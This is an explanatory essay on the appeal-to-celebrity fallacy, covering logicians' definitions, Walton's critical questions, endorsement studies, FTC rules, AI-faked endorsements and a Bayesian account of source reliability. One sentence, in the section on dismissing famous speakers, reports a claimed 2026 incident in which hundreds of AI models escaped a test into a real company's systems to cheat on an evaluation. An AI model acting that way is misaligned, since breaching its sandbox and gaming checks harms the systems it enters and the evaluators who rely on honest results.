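# Appeal to celebrity: when a famous person's endorsement is evidence, from advertisements to AI warnings

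## What an appeal to celebrity is and why it is called a fallacy

An appeal to celebrity is an argument that asks people to accept a claim because a famous person endorses it, regardless of how strong the reasons for it are. Guides to reasoning class it as a fallacy, an argument that persuades people more than it should, and treat it as a form of the much older appeal to authority. A celebrity here is someone who draws public attention on subjects unrelated to the work or talent that made them known. Most stock examples come from advertising, but the argument also appears in election campaigns, religion and the public dispute over AI.

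For the Super Bowl in February 2026, Amazon made a commercial for its AI assistant, Alexa+. By Amazon's account, the actor Chris Hemsworth comes home, decides that the assistant is plotting against him, imagines a string of disasters and ends up finding it helpful. That autumn, a campaign called Team Human began collecting signatures for a global slowdown of AI development. Its web page, *#TeamHuman*, has the line "Led by your favorite creators with 300M+ subscribers" at the top and, further down, a wall of YouTube presenters headed by Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers.

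Amazon wants people to welcome AI into the kitchen, and Team Human wants governments to slow it down. Yet a viewer who thinks "Hemsworth came round to it, so it must be safe" and a visitor to the campaign's page who thinks "Mark Rober signed, so AI must be getting out of control" are reasoning in the same way. The commercial is mostly a joke, and the campaign's page also gives reasons and cites scientists, so neither has to persuade people like this. The fallacy is in the inference, which an audience can make even if nobody asks them to.

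### Bennett's definition and its exception

*Appeal to Celebrity*, Bo Bennett's entry in the online fallacy catalogue Logically Fallacious, defines the error as accepting a celebrity's claim based on the speaker's status and "not on the strength of the argument". In its basic form, Celebrity 1 says to use product Y, and therefore we should use product Y. In Bennett's example, Tom Cruise says on television that Billy Boy Butter is the best-tasting butter there is, and the conclusion is that it must be, because Cruise is awesome. Bennett accepts that Cruise is awesome, and even that he sincerely loves the butter, but Cruise knows no more about the taste of butter than anyone else does.

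Bennett's first line supports the second only with an unstated premise, something like "what Tom Cruise tells people about butter is usually right". Nothing in a film career supports that premise. The same argument would be fairly sensible if a professional dairy taster replaced Cruise, which is why logicians call this an informal fallacy. The fault lies in the speaker's lack of relevant expertise rather than in the argument's form.

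Bennett allows one exception. An endorsement can be a "valid (but not sufficient) reason" for wanting a product if the celebrity endorses it out of love rather than for money, and the product bears directly on what made the celebrity famous. Bennett admits to being unable to think of an example. One likely explanation is that the companies whose products are most closely related to a star's fame also have the most reason to pay for the star's endorsement.

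### Lack of knowledge and lack of disinterest

The Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Celebrity* describes the form more broadly, so that the thing endorsed may be a brand, a candidate or a cause. Its main example is Richard Nixon's 1968 presidential campaign, whose staff kept separate lists of political and celebrity endorsers and filmed a commercial with the singer Connie Francis. The site classifies the fallacy as a misleading appeal to authority. The Fallacy Files' *Misleading Appeal to Authority* traces that category to the philosopher John Locke, who described arguers who cite the opinions of men who have "gained a name" by their learning, eminence, power or some other cause. Hearers keep quiet because questioning such men would look immodest. Locke lists learning alongside power, although only learning gives the hearer any reason to think the opinion true.

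The Fallacy Files finds two faults in the celebrity version, one of which is lack of knowledge. Most celebrities are actors or sports stars who seldom know much about what they endorse, so anyone who relies on them is relying on a false authority, a source that people treat as an authority on a question it has no special knowledge of. The notorious example is a cough-syrup commercial in which an actor said, "I'm not a doctor, but I play one on TV." Mental Floss' *Who Originally Said "I'm Not A Doctor"* dates it to 1984 and identifies the product as Vicks Formula 44 and the actor as Chris Robinson, who played Dr. Rick Webber in the soap opera *General Hospital*. After a court convicted Robinson of tax evasion in 1985, the company gave the part to Peter Bergman, who played a doctor in a different soap opera. The commercial seems to have relied on the role rather than on the actor's knowledge.

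The endorsement guides of the US Federal Trade Commission (2014), the agency that polices advertising, require that anyone an advertisement presents as an expert, "directly or by implication", actually have the relevant expertise. Unusually, the speaker in the Vicks advertisement openly denied being a doctor, and the campaign still succeeded well enough for the company to recast it.

The other fault is that celebrities often have a personal interest in what they endorse. Advertisers pay most celebrities who endorse products. Those who speak up for charities or politicians probably get no money, but they often gain from being associated with a good cause or from the publicity that a controversy brings.

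A celebrity endorsement can have one of these faults without the other. Michael Jordan is famous for playing basketball, and Palomar College's *Celebrity Endorsement*, a teaching page on fallacies, allows that it may be reasonable to trust his judgment on basketball shoes. So the complaint about knowledge doesn't apply to shoes, though it still applies to underwear, which he has also advertised for decades. The complaint about money applies even to the shoes, because someone who knows a lot about shoes can still praise the pair that pays best.

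Real experts can have the same trouble. A later edition of the guides (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) includes the example of a physician who calls an anti-snoring product the best ever in a television advertisement. Viewers would expect the doctor to receive a reasonable fee but not a percentage of sales, so the advertisement has to disclose a percentage. A film star who praises the taste of a food in a commercial does not have to disclose even a million-dollar payment, because viewers already assume the star is paid and can discount for it. The lack of a disclosure requirement does not make the star's praise better evidence about the food.

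### The contrast with expert opinion

Relying on another person's word can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career separating the reasonable cases from the bad ones. In *On a razor's edge*, Walton (2014) sets out the argument from expert opinion, in which we infer that a claim is probably true because someone with knowledge of the subject asserts it. Its two premises are that source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains proposition A, and that E asserts that A is true. The conclusion that A is true is defeasible, meaning that a hearer may accept it for now but should drop it if a good objection turns up.

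Walton attaches six critical questions to the scheme, and a hypothetical example in the Federal Trade Commission's guides is a good test of them. A well-known tennis player, in the best months of a long career, tells a talk-show host that the improvement came from seeing the ball better after laser eye surgery. The player names the clinic and praises its kind doctors and the short recovery, but does not mention a contract under which the clinic pays for such comments. Suppose a viewer concludes that surgery at this clinic is a good choice for people with poor sight.

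| Question | Walton's wording | The tennis player's endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | Very credible, about tennis. |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field F that A is in? | No. The claim belongs to eye surgery, where the player has only been a patient. |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | That one operation went well. Nothing follows about other patients. |
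| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Doubtful, because the clinic pays the player and the audience does not know it. |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Unknown. The player cites no eye surgeon. |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | On one recovery and a run of good results, which training or luck might also explain. |

When Walton builds the scheme into a computer model of argument, the questions put the burden of proof on different people. The expert's standing and field are ordinary premises, which the person making the argument must have in place. That person must also produce the backup evidence if someone asks for it. But anyone who doubts the expert's honesty, or suspects that other experts disagree, must give some evidence for the doubt; otherwise the argument stands. The tennis player's endorsement fails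 before these differences matter, because the player is not an expert on eye surgery. In his earliest list of questions, from 1989, Walton asked whether a supposed expert was really one, or merely someone cited for popularity or celebrity.

The player is still well placed to say how the operation felt and whether driving at night has become easier. Logicians treat this as a different kind of argument, based on a person's position to know, which requires no expertise. It supports a much smaller conclusion than the one the viewer drew.

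Not everyone accepts that experts deserve better treatment. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, Mizrahi argues that an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's saying so makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of expert performance show it does not. Walton answers that the scheme creates only a presumption, which holds until someone gives a reason to abandon it, and does not assert a certainty or a statistical frequency. This answer seems too quick, because a presumption in favour of experts needs some ground, and the obvious one is that they are right more often than other people.

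But Mizrahi's argument also has a weakness. Mizrahi reasons that novices guess and that guessers are right half the time, so an expert who does no better than a novice does no better than chance. That rate holds only when a question has two equally likely answers, and novices usually know something. How far to trust experts probably varies a good deal by field. None of this makes a celebrity's endorsement stronger evidence on an unfamiliar subject, where the celebrity is a novice.

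### Dismissing a claim because its speaker is famous

The clinic may still be excellent even though the tennis player's endorsement is poor evidence. Walton borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that explains why. A rebutter is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutter is a reason to think that the evidence given for a claim does not support it. In Pollock's example, an observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object might still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence of its color. Learning that a speaker is merely famous undercuts the endorsement in the same way, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that the claim is false.

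People make this mistake often enough that a reader of Bennett's site asked whether it had a name. *Argument against authority fallacy?*, the resulting forum thread, gives this example: a celebrity argues that the United States should adopt single-payer health care; nobody should care what celebrities think just because they are celebrities; therefore, the United States should not adopt it. Both premises may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about celebrities rather than health care.

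Replies in the thread offered two labels, poisoning the well and the genetic fallacy. Poisoning the well means discrediting a speaker in advance so that nobody weighs what they say. The genetic fallacy means judging a claim by where it came from. The second label fits well, because the Fallacy Files also classes misleading appeals to authority as genetic fallacies. A fan who accepts a claim because a celebrity made it and a scoffer who rejects it for the same reason both make the mistake of letting the speaker's identity settle a question about something else.

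The same person can easily accept one celebrity's opinion and dismiss another's. The reader who started the thread complained that right-wing commentators dismiss "disconnected Hollywood elites" but seldom do the same to right-wing celebrities, though the reader gave no count to support this. In *Appeal to False Authority*, a neighbouring entry on Logically Fallacious, Bennett advises watching for confirmation bias, since people who want someone to be an authority will look for signs that they are. Bennett also warns against pigeonholing: a fly-fisherman can be an expert in law, and a patent clerk, as Einstein once was, can be an expert in quantum mechanics. Walton's field question is about what a person knows, which can't be determined just from the job that made them famous.

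It also matters whether the famous person has offered an argument. A hearer can fairly set aside a bare endorsement because it contains nothing to answer, but the premises of an argument are true or false whoever states them. One signatory on the Team Human page is Joseph's Machines, a YouTube channel with 7.7 million subscribers. The channel says it signed because of an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI models broke out of a test and into a real company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Someone who disagrees might dispute that description, or accept it and deny that it justifies a worldwide slowdown, but dismissing the channel as "just a YouTuber" doesn't answer the argument.

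### Proof, attention and credit

Many disputes about famous names come from confusing the different ways speakers use them. A speaker may offer a name as proof, use it to get attention, or give it to credit a quotation. The easiest way to tell these uses apart is to remove the name. If the case for the claim then fails, the name was serving as proof, and Walton's questions apply. If the case is just as strong but fewer people listen to it, the name was there to get attention.

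The most innocent reason to name someone is to give them credit, but people still mistake the name for proof. The same forum reader described quoting someone who had put a point well, naming them to avoid plagiarism, and then seeing opponents reject the quotation because of who said it. The argument would have been just as good without the name.

Advertisers openly seek attention, and using celebrities to get it is not fallacious. Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* (2026) cites a count by the advertising-technology firm XR Extreme Reach in which 61% of Super Bowl ads featured celebrities, and quotes Kerry Benson of the research company Kantar as saying "Celebrities get your attention". How much of that attention turns into belief or sales is an empirical question.

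A speaker can also move from one use to another within a few sentences. In October 2026 *The New York Times* asked Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor with a voluntary United Nations role as an advocate on digital governance, why anyone should listen to an actor about AI. "Don't listen to an actor," he answered in a video, which Ray (2026) reported under the headline *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*. According to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026), he went on to refer viewers to *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and to people who work on AI safety and policy. Up to this point, he was using his fame to direct attention elsewhere.

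Then he added that he had read all those things himself, and that for anyone who didn't want to, listening to him was "a shortcut". He was asking viewers for a limited kind of trust, as a reporter of what experts think. Whether he would be a good one depends on what exactly Russell or Bengio asserted (Walton's opinion question) and whether he understood it (another question from the 1989 list). A viewer could settle both by doing the reading, but that would take the time the shortcut was meant to save.

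## How much a famous name changes what people believe and do

On average, putting a celebrity in an advertisement changes people's responses to it very little. But a well-chosen celebrity seems to make people like the product much more, and a badly chosen one seems to make them like it less. Researchers have also credited single endorsements by Angelina Jolie and Oprah Winfrey with large changes in what people did outside the laboratory.

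### How an endorsement works

Marketing researchers have proposed several ways an endorsement could work, and Knoll and Matthes (2017) review most of them in *The effectiveness of celebrity endorsements*. The simplest is that people tend to look at a face they know, and some of their attention may spread to whatever is beside it. Viewers may also watch the star and miss the brand, which worries advertisers.

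Celebrities can also persuade people by being liked. People prefer their likes and dislikes to be consistent, so someone who likes an actor has a reason to like a certain coffee when they see that the actor likes it. This fondness for the actor can be strong because audiences come to feel close to performers they have never met, a one-sided bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship.

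A product can also take on some of a celebrity's image, as when a glamorous star makes a perfume seem expensive. This effect depends largely on how well the celebrity fits the product. A good-looking model suits cosmetics, but an athlete is an odd choice to sell a guitar.

Unlike these routes, perceived credibility has much to do with whether the endorsed claim is true, because a viewer who thinks the star knows the subject treats the endorsement as something like expert opinion. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) combined 250 results from 53 articles on influencers, people with a large online following. Credibility, trustworthiness and expertise were among the qualities that mattered most for followers' attitudes. But these are followers' impressions, and an actor who plays a doctor can also seem credible.

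### Being believed and being heard

In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (2020), Archer, Cawston and colleagues define epistemic power as a person's ability to influence what others think, believe and know, and to help or hinder others in exerting such influence. They trace celebrities' epistemic power to credibility and attention.

Someone has a credibility excess when people believe them more than their knowledge warrants. Archer and colleagues argue that some celebrities have a credibility excess on political questions, mainly among their fans and people who take little interest in politics. They cite a study of Canadian students in which some musicians swayed only those who liked their style of music. One possible reason is that people who admire someone's singing also come to think well of their other qualities. Another is the parasocial bond, in which fans know a star "in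 somewhat the same way they know their chosen friends", as Horton and Wohl put it in 1956.

Attention can give a person influence even when nobody finds them more credible. Archer and colleagues give the example of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who threatened to keep bombing until a major newspaper published his manifesto against technology. The threat can't have made many readers trust him more. But once the manifesto was published, some people who were already inclined to agree with him could read it, and may have come to accept it.

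A celebrity can also direct attention to other people. In 2016 the actor Robert De Niro encouraged Americans on the *Today Show* to watch *Vaxxed*, an anti-vaccination film. Archer and colleagues describe him as sending viewers to people who would otherwise have had a much smaller audience, rather than trying to get his own testimony accepted. Joseph Gordon-Levitt did much the same when he referred viewers to Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Whether this does any good depends on the film or book the celebrity recommends.

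Celebrities affect which subjects people think about at all, so they can influence even a viewer who never takes a celebrity's word for anything. The activist Tarana Burke was using the phrase "me too" about sexual assault by 2007, but it drew wide attention only after Alyssa Milano and other famous actors began using it. Public criticism does little to limit this kind of influence, because arguing with a celebrity gives the celebrity more publicity.

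### What the experiments found

Knoll and Matthes pooled 46 experiments with 10,357 participants. In each one, some participants saw a real celebrity endorse something, and a control group saw the same thing with no endorsement or with a non-celebrity endorser.

The two researchers converted every result into a standardized mean difference, or d, which is the celebrity group's average score minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). A d of 0 means the celebrity made no difference, and a negative d means the control group responded better. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 puts the average person in the celebrity group ahead of about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the celebrity had no effect.

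Across all the responses in the 46 studies, the average d was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17. That is indistinguishable from zero. Knoll and Matthes found no average effect on awareness of the product, on attitudes toward the advertisement or on intentions to buy or use the product. The one clear average effect was on attitudes toward the product itself, and only when the control group saw no endorsement at all. Archer and colleagues summarize the meta-analysis as showing a positive effect on consumers' attitudes, which leaves out that condition. It matters a good deal:

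| What the control group saw | Effect of the celebrity on attitude toward the product (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| An unknown model or athlete | −0.32 | −0.73 to 0.08 |
| A quality seal or award | −0.44 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| A government employee | −0.45 | −1.01 to 0.12 |
| Another brand as endorser | −0.58 | −1.16 to 0.01 |

Participants liked a product more when a celebrity endorsed it than when it had no endorsement, but they liked it even more when it had a quality seal or an award. A seal at least suggests that somebody has tested the product.

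The effect also varied with the celebrity. Men did better than women, actors did better than models, musicians and television hosts, and celebrities who suited the product did better than those who did not. The best result (d = 0.90) came from a well-matched male actor who endorsed the product implicitly, by appearing with it or using it without saying anything in its favor. The average participant in that case liked the product more than about 82% of the control group did. The worst result (d = −0.96) came from a poorly matched female model who endorsed the product explicitly. The average participant in that case liked the product less than about 83% of the control group did.

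These extremes are predictions from a statistical model that adds up the separate effects of sex, profession, fit and other factors. They are less reliable than an average over many experiments on well-matched male actors would be. The model also accounts for more than 90% of the differences between studies, which is suspiciously high given so many factors and so few experiments.

Knoll and Matthes expected explicit endorsements to work better than implicit ones but found the opposite. They suggest that open praise reminds people that someone is trying to sell them something. If so, celebrities persuade best when they make no claim for the viewer to accept or reject. Liking and association would explain this more easily than trust in the celebrity's judgment.

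Almost all the experiments measured responses immediately after participants saw the advertisement, and most used print advertisements or something similar. They also measured what people intended to do, which only roughly predicts what they later do.

### Jolie, Winfrey and the vaccine survey

On 14 May 2013 *The New York Times* published an article by Angelina Jolie about her decision to have both breasts removed after learning that she carried a mutation in BRCA1, one of two genes in which inherited mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter*, looked for the article's effect on BRCA testing in the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women. The number of women tested each day rose from 0.71 per 100,000 in the 15 business days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 business days after it. Over the same weeks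 of 2012 the rate had fallen from 0.58 to 0.55, so the increase beyond the normal pattern was 0.42 plus 0.03, or 0.45 tests a day per 100,000 women, a rise of 64%.

The timing makes it hard to think of another cause, although the study cannot separate the effect of Jolie's article from that of the news coverage that followed. It is less clear who benefited. Cancer Research UK (2016) published a comment that the extra tests did not seem to have found more women at high risk. Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, used the same database over a longer period and excluded women once they were diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer, because their operations would then have been treatment rather than prevention. They found that preventive mastectomies did rise after the article, but not among women who had already had the BRCA test. The result also weakened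 when they excluded women with very early, non-invasive breast cancers.

Jolie's article was also an unusual endorsement, because she described her own experience and encouraged women, especially those with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, to consult medical experts. Many readers may simply have learned that the test existed, so the 64% is a better measure of her article's reach than of trust in her medical judgment.

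Oprah Winfrey's support for Barack Obama was closer to an ordinary endorsement. She announced it in May 2007, before the Democratic primaries in which he ran against Hillary Clinton. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes*, Garthwaite and Moore (2012) used the 2005 circulation of her magazine in 2,610 counties as a nonpolitical measure of where her fans lived. Obama did better where more people bought the magazine, after allowing for race, sex, age, income, education and many other factors. In states that held primaries, 10% higher circulation was associated with a vote share about 0.34 percentage points higher. Adding up the counties, they estimated that the endorsement brought him 1,015,559 votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 423,123 to 1,596,995. He led Clinton by 278,966 votes in the states they studied.

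CBS News reported an objection from the CNN analyst Bill Schneider and others that people who buy Winfrey's magazine might have preferred Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore had tested for this in several ways. The magazine's circulation did not predict Obama's vote in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, and the circulation of similar magazines did not predict support for him in 2008. Donations to Obama also rose more after the endorsement in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold best.

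These tests answer much of the objection, but the size of the effect is still a reason for doubt. Garthwaite and Moore estimate by the same method that the endorsement brought out about 2.2 million extra voters in a contest with 33.4 million votes, which is a lot for one endorsement. Magazine sales may reflect some other difference between the counties. Winfrey is also not a typical celebrity. Garthwaite and Moore chose her partly because, if any celebrity's endorsement had a measurable effect, hers probably would. The broadcaster KQED cites a 2010 report from North Carolina State University in which endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help political candidates.

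The third study asked people directly whom they trust. In January 2009, Freed and colleagues at the University of Michigan sent a survey on vaccine safety to 2,521 parents, and 62% replied. According to CIDRAP's *Surveys* (2011), a news report on infectious disease research, 2% of parents trusted celebrities a lot on the subject and 24% trusted them somewhat, while 76% put the most trust in their child's doctor. But people may not be good judges of what sways them. In a poll that Garthwaite and Moore cite, 69% said Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, while 60% thought it would help Obama.

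This research doesn't show whether the endorsed claims were true. It measured how audiences responded, and they can respond in the same way to a false claim. Some of the products in the experiments were fictitious, so participants who liked them better could not have been right or wrong about their quality. When Winfrey chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, sales rose from 12,000 copies in the three months before to 643,000 in the three months after. When she chose James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, they rose from 38,000 to more than 3.1 million. That book was sold as a memoir, but Frey later admitted that he had made parts of it up. A weak response doesn't show that a claim is false, either. If parents ignored a celebrity who recommended vaccination, the advice would still be good.

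### Advertising rules and fake endorsements

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) interpret the law and are not laws themselves, but the agency can act against advertisers who depart from them. Under the guides, a message is an endorsement if consumers are likely to think it reflects the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A famous golfer who silently hits balls in a commercial is therefore endorsing the balls. An actor who reads out praise that someone else wrote for an exercise machine is endorsing it, but an actor who only explains how the machine works and how to order it is not.

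Advertisers must also make sure an endorsement reflects the endorser's honest opinion. They may keep using a celebrity's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe the celebrity still holds that opinion. Anyone an advertisement presents as a user of the product must use it. An AI-generated persona can't meet that condition because it "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", as a vice president of NAD, which reviews advertising claims, says in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026).

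The FTC expects more of experts. In one of its examples, a dermatologist calls an acne treatment "clinically proven" after reading a write-up of a badly flawed study. The dermatologist can be liable, because someone with medical training should have seen the flaws. Celebrities without such training can be liable if they go beyond their own experience or say something they should know is deceptive. For example, a celebrity who has watched a roaster undercook five chickens in twenty minutes can be liable for telling viewers that twenty minutes is enough. Advertisers still need evidence for what a star says in their ads, because they can't use an endorsement to make a claim that would be deceptive if they made it themselves.

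These rules mostly cover endorsers who have agreed to take part, but AI image generators have made it easy to fake an endorsement without the person's consent. In September 2026 Arielle Pardes reported in *The Guardian* on Emily Schuman, a lifestyle blogger with more than 500,000 Instagram followers. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) recounts that an old selfie of Schuman's had turned up in an advertisement for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of, in which she seemed to hold a vial of a weight-loss drug. Other fakes showed her applying a brand of foundation and promoting a blood-testing company. Two months later the basketball player LeBron James sued the developers of a betting app, alleging that they used AI-generated images of him in their marketing without his permission, according to gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using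 AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026).

The FTC's definition of an endorsement can include a person's likeness, so a fake like the one of Schuman would seem to count as an endorsement and to break the rule on honest opinion. It is also worse evidence than a paid endorsement. The tennis player who was paid to praise an eye clinic had at least had the operation, but Schuman had no experience of Gala to report.

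Schuman's followers noticed the weight-loss advertisement before she did because it seemed out of character for her. She and her manager reported it to Meta, which owns Instagram, and had to badger the company for weeks to get it taken down. The foundation advertisement, which suited a lifestyle blogger better, was still circulating when Pardes wrote.

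## When a famous person's word is evidence

Whoever faked Emily Schuman's endorsement of a weight-loss drug would have made the same picture whether or not the drug worked, so the picture is not evidence that the drug works. The same reasoning applies to genuine endorsements, because a statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false.

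Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, quantify this idea with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise a hearer's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

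### From reliability to belief

Hearers rarely know how reliable a speaker is, so Hahn and colleagues give the speaker's reliability a probability of its own. The chance that a speaker endorses a true claim is then a weighted average:

P(endorses | true) = P(reliable) × P(endorses | true, reliable) + P(unreliable) × P(endorses | true, unreliable)

The same sum with "false" in place of "true" gives the bottom half of the likelihood ratio.

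In an invented example, a reliable source endorses a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, while an unreliable source endorses either with probability 0.5. A hearer initially gives the claim a probability of 0.40. Then a celebrity from an unrelated field endorses it, and the hearer thinks there is a 5% chance that this celebrity is reliable on the subject.

The celebrity would endorse a true claim with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52, and a false one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48, a ratio of 1.08. Multiplying the hearer's starting odds of 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.67, by 1.08 gives odds of 0.72, which is a probability of 0.42.

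| Endorser (illustrative figures) | Chance of being reliable | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would say it for pay either way | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.40 |
| One celebrity | 5% | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| Ten celebrities who judge independently | 5% each | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| Ten celebrities who all rely on one briefing | 5% | About 1.08 | About 0.42 |
| One specialist | 70% | 3.5 | 0.70 |

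So the celebrity's word is evidence, but it shifts a belief by only two percentage points, which most people would not notice. A fan who shows a credibility excess by wrongly crediting the celebrity with a specialist's 70% reliability ends up 70% confident in the claim.

Making reliable sources more accurate would make little difference, because nearly all the doubt is about whether the celebrity is a reliable source at all. Even if reliable sources never made mistakes, so that 0.9 and 0.1 became 1 and 0, the celebrity's endorsement would bring the hearer's belief only to 0.42. Hahn and colleagues show more generally that a partly reliable source can change a belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports.

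A speaker's ignorance pushes the ratio toward 1 but never below it, so in Pollock's terms it undercuts the endorsement without rebutting the claim. A hearer needs a reason to think the speaker endorses false claims more readily than true ones before believing the opposite of what the speaker says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) calls such a source anti-reliable and gives the example of a used-car dealer who says one vehicle is better than another.

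"Reliable" also combines knowledge and honesty. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) separates them in a network of probabilities meant to capture the concerns behind Walton's critical questions. The paid endorser in the table may know the product thoroughly, but that knowledge makes no difference, because the endorsement would be the same if the product were bad.

### Counting names

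If the ten celebrities in the example judge independently, the hearer multiplies their likelihood ratios, and belief rises from 0.40 to 0.60. One specialist would still raise it more, and it would take sixteen such celebrities to match her.

Celebrities who sign the same statement have seldom reached their views independently. If ten of them rely on one briefing and it is wrong, they are all wrong together, so the other nine names add almost nothing to the first. Even if a good specialist wrote the briefing and the celebrities repeat it accurately, the hearer gets at most one specialist's opinion, which they could get by reading the briefing.

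Refusals are evidence too. Suppose the organizers asked twenty celebrities, and ten signed while ten declined because they judged the claim false. In the example, each refusal has a ratio of 0.48 to 0.52, which cancels one signature, so belief returns to 0.40. Real people also decline because they are busy or never sign anything, and those refusals are little evidence about the claim. A reader who sees only the signatures can't tell which kind of refusals there were.

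*How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?* (Hornikx, Harris and Boekema, 2017) tested whether people can do this arithmetic intuitively. Its 146 Dutch participants read dialogues about municipal plans. In one version, a professor of retail marketing who is right in 80% of such cases says that closing a street to cars will bring the shops more customers. Road workers, who are right in 52.5% of cases, say it won't. By Bayes' theorem, it would take about 14 road workers to outweigh the professor, if the workers judge independently.

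Participants asked for more laypeople when the expert was better and for fewer when the laypeople were better. The Bayesian predictions explained 54% of the variation in the average answers, and 91% once the researchers left out an implausible expert who was right 99.99% of the time. Participants rarely gave a number above 50, even where the formula gave more than 200. They had a big advantage over anyone reading a list of famous signatories, because the experimenters told them how often the expert and the laypeople were right.

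### How people weigh the source and the message

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments on how people combine what they hear with who says it. In one, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues, including one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the source and the number of experiments mattered, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* scored higher than the two effects added together would give. The theory predicts this, because doubt about a source shrinks the effect of everything it reports.

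The other experiment happened to include something close to a celebrity endorsement. In it, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated whether an energy drink called FIZZ would give them more energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strongest message cited laboratory tests, and the weakest focused on the drink's bubbles and name. The medium-strength message quoted a leading tennis player who felt "stronger, fitter and better after every sip" and a football team that drank it before every game.

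The source made a significant difference only to the message with the athletes, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. In that case, it was not measurably less persuasive than the laboratory results. Perhaps the students assumed that a watchdog would pass on testimonials only if they had some merit. But each group had only 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. It was also a fairly easy test for the theory to pass, because the theory predicts that source and message will interact but allows the effect to go in either direction, depending on how convincing the argument is overall.

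Harris and colleagues went further by predicting actual ratings. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model. Those experts were anonymous, but *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) tested a similar model on famous people. In the summer of 2015, 252 American participants rated the trustworthiness and political expertise of five presidential candidates. They also estimated how likely an honest or dishonest, expert or inexpert person would be to support a good or a bad policy. Then they read that a candidate had supported or attacked an unnamed policy, and said how likely the policy was to be good.

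Madsen made the predictions from these ratings and did not adjust them to improve the fit. The predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers, but for only 46% of the variation between individual answers when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it. When Bernie Sanders supported the policy, the average belief rose to 65 out of 100, from an assumed starting point of 50. It fell to 31 when Donald Trump supported the policy and rose to 64 when he attacked it.

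Most participants were Democrats, and they treated Trump as anti-reliable. That can be sensible when judging whether a policy is good, since a politician with opposite aims may well favor policies a voter would dislike. It is much harder to defend on a question of fact, such as whether a vaccine works.

Collins and colleagues found that a claim also changes what people think of the speaker. Their participants read, for example, that a clinical nurse specialist had called valium one of the best remedies for a severe cough. People thought less of a source who said something unexpected, and more of one who said something they already believed. The same adjustment follows from the model. If a hearer in the worked example gives a claim only a 5% chance and the specialist endorses it, belief in the claim should rise to 16% and trust in the specialist should fall from 70% to 40%. This is rational,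 but it means that hearers who start out badly wrong will lower their trust in the people who could correct them.

### Where the fame came from

The result in the example depends mostly on the 5% and the 70%, which Bayes' theorem does not supply. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* returns to Mizrahi's doubts about experts, which are about numbers of this kind. If experts in a field were as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one, their ratio would be 1, like the paid endorser's.

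Fame is a good clue to someone's reliability on a question when they earned it by working on that question and people who can detect errors judged the work. A mathematician famous for a proof that other mathematicians have checked is very likely right about the theorem. An actor's fame depends on audiences who may be excellent judges of acting but have had no occasion to test the actor on anything else.

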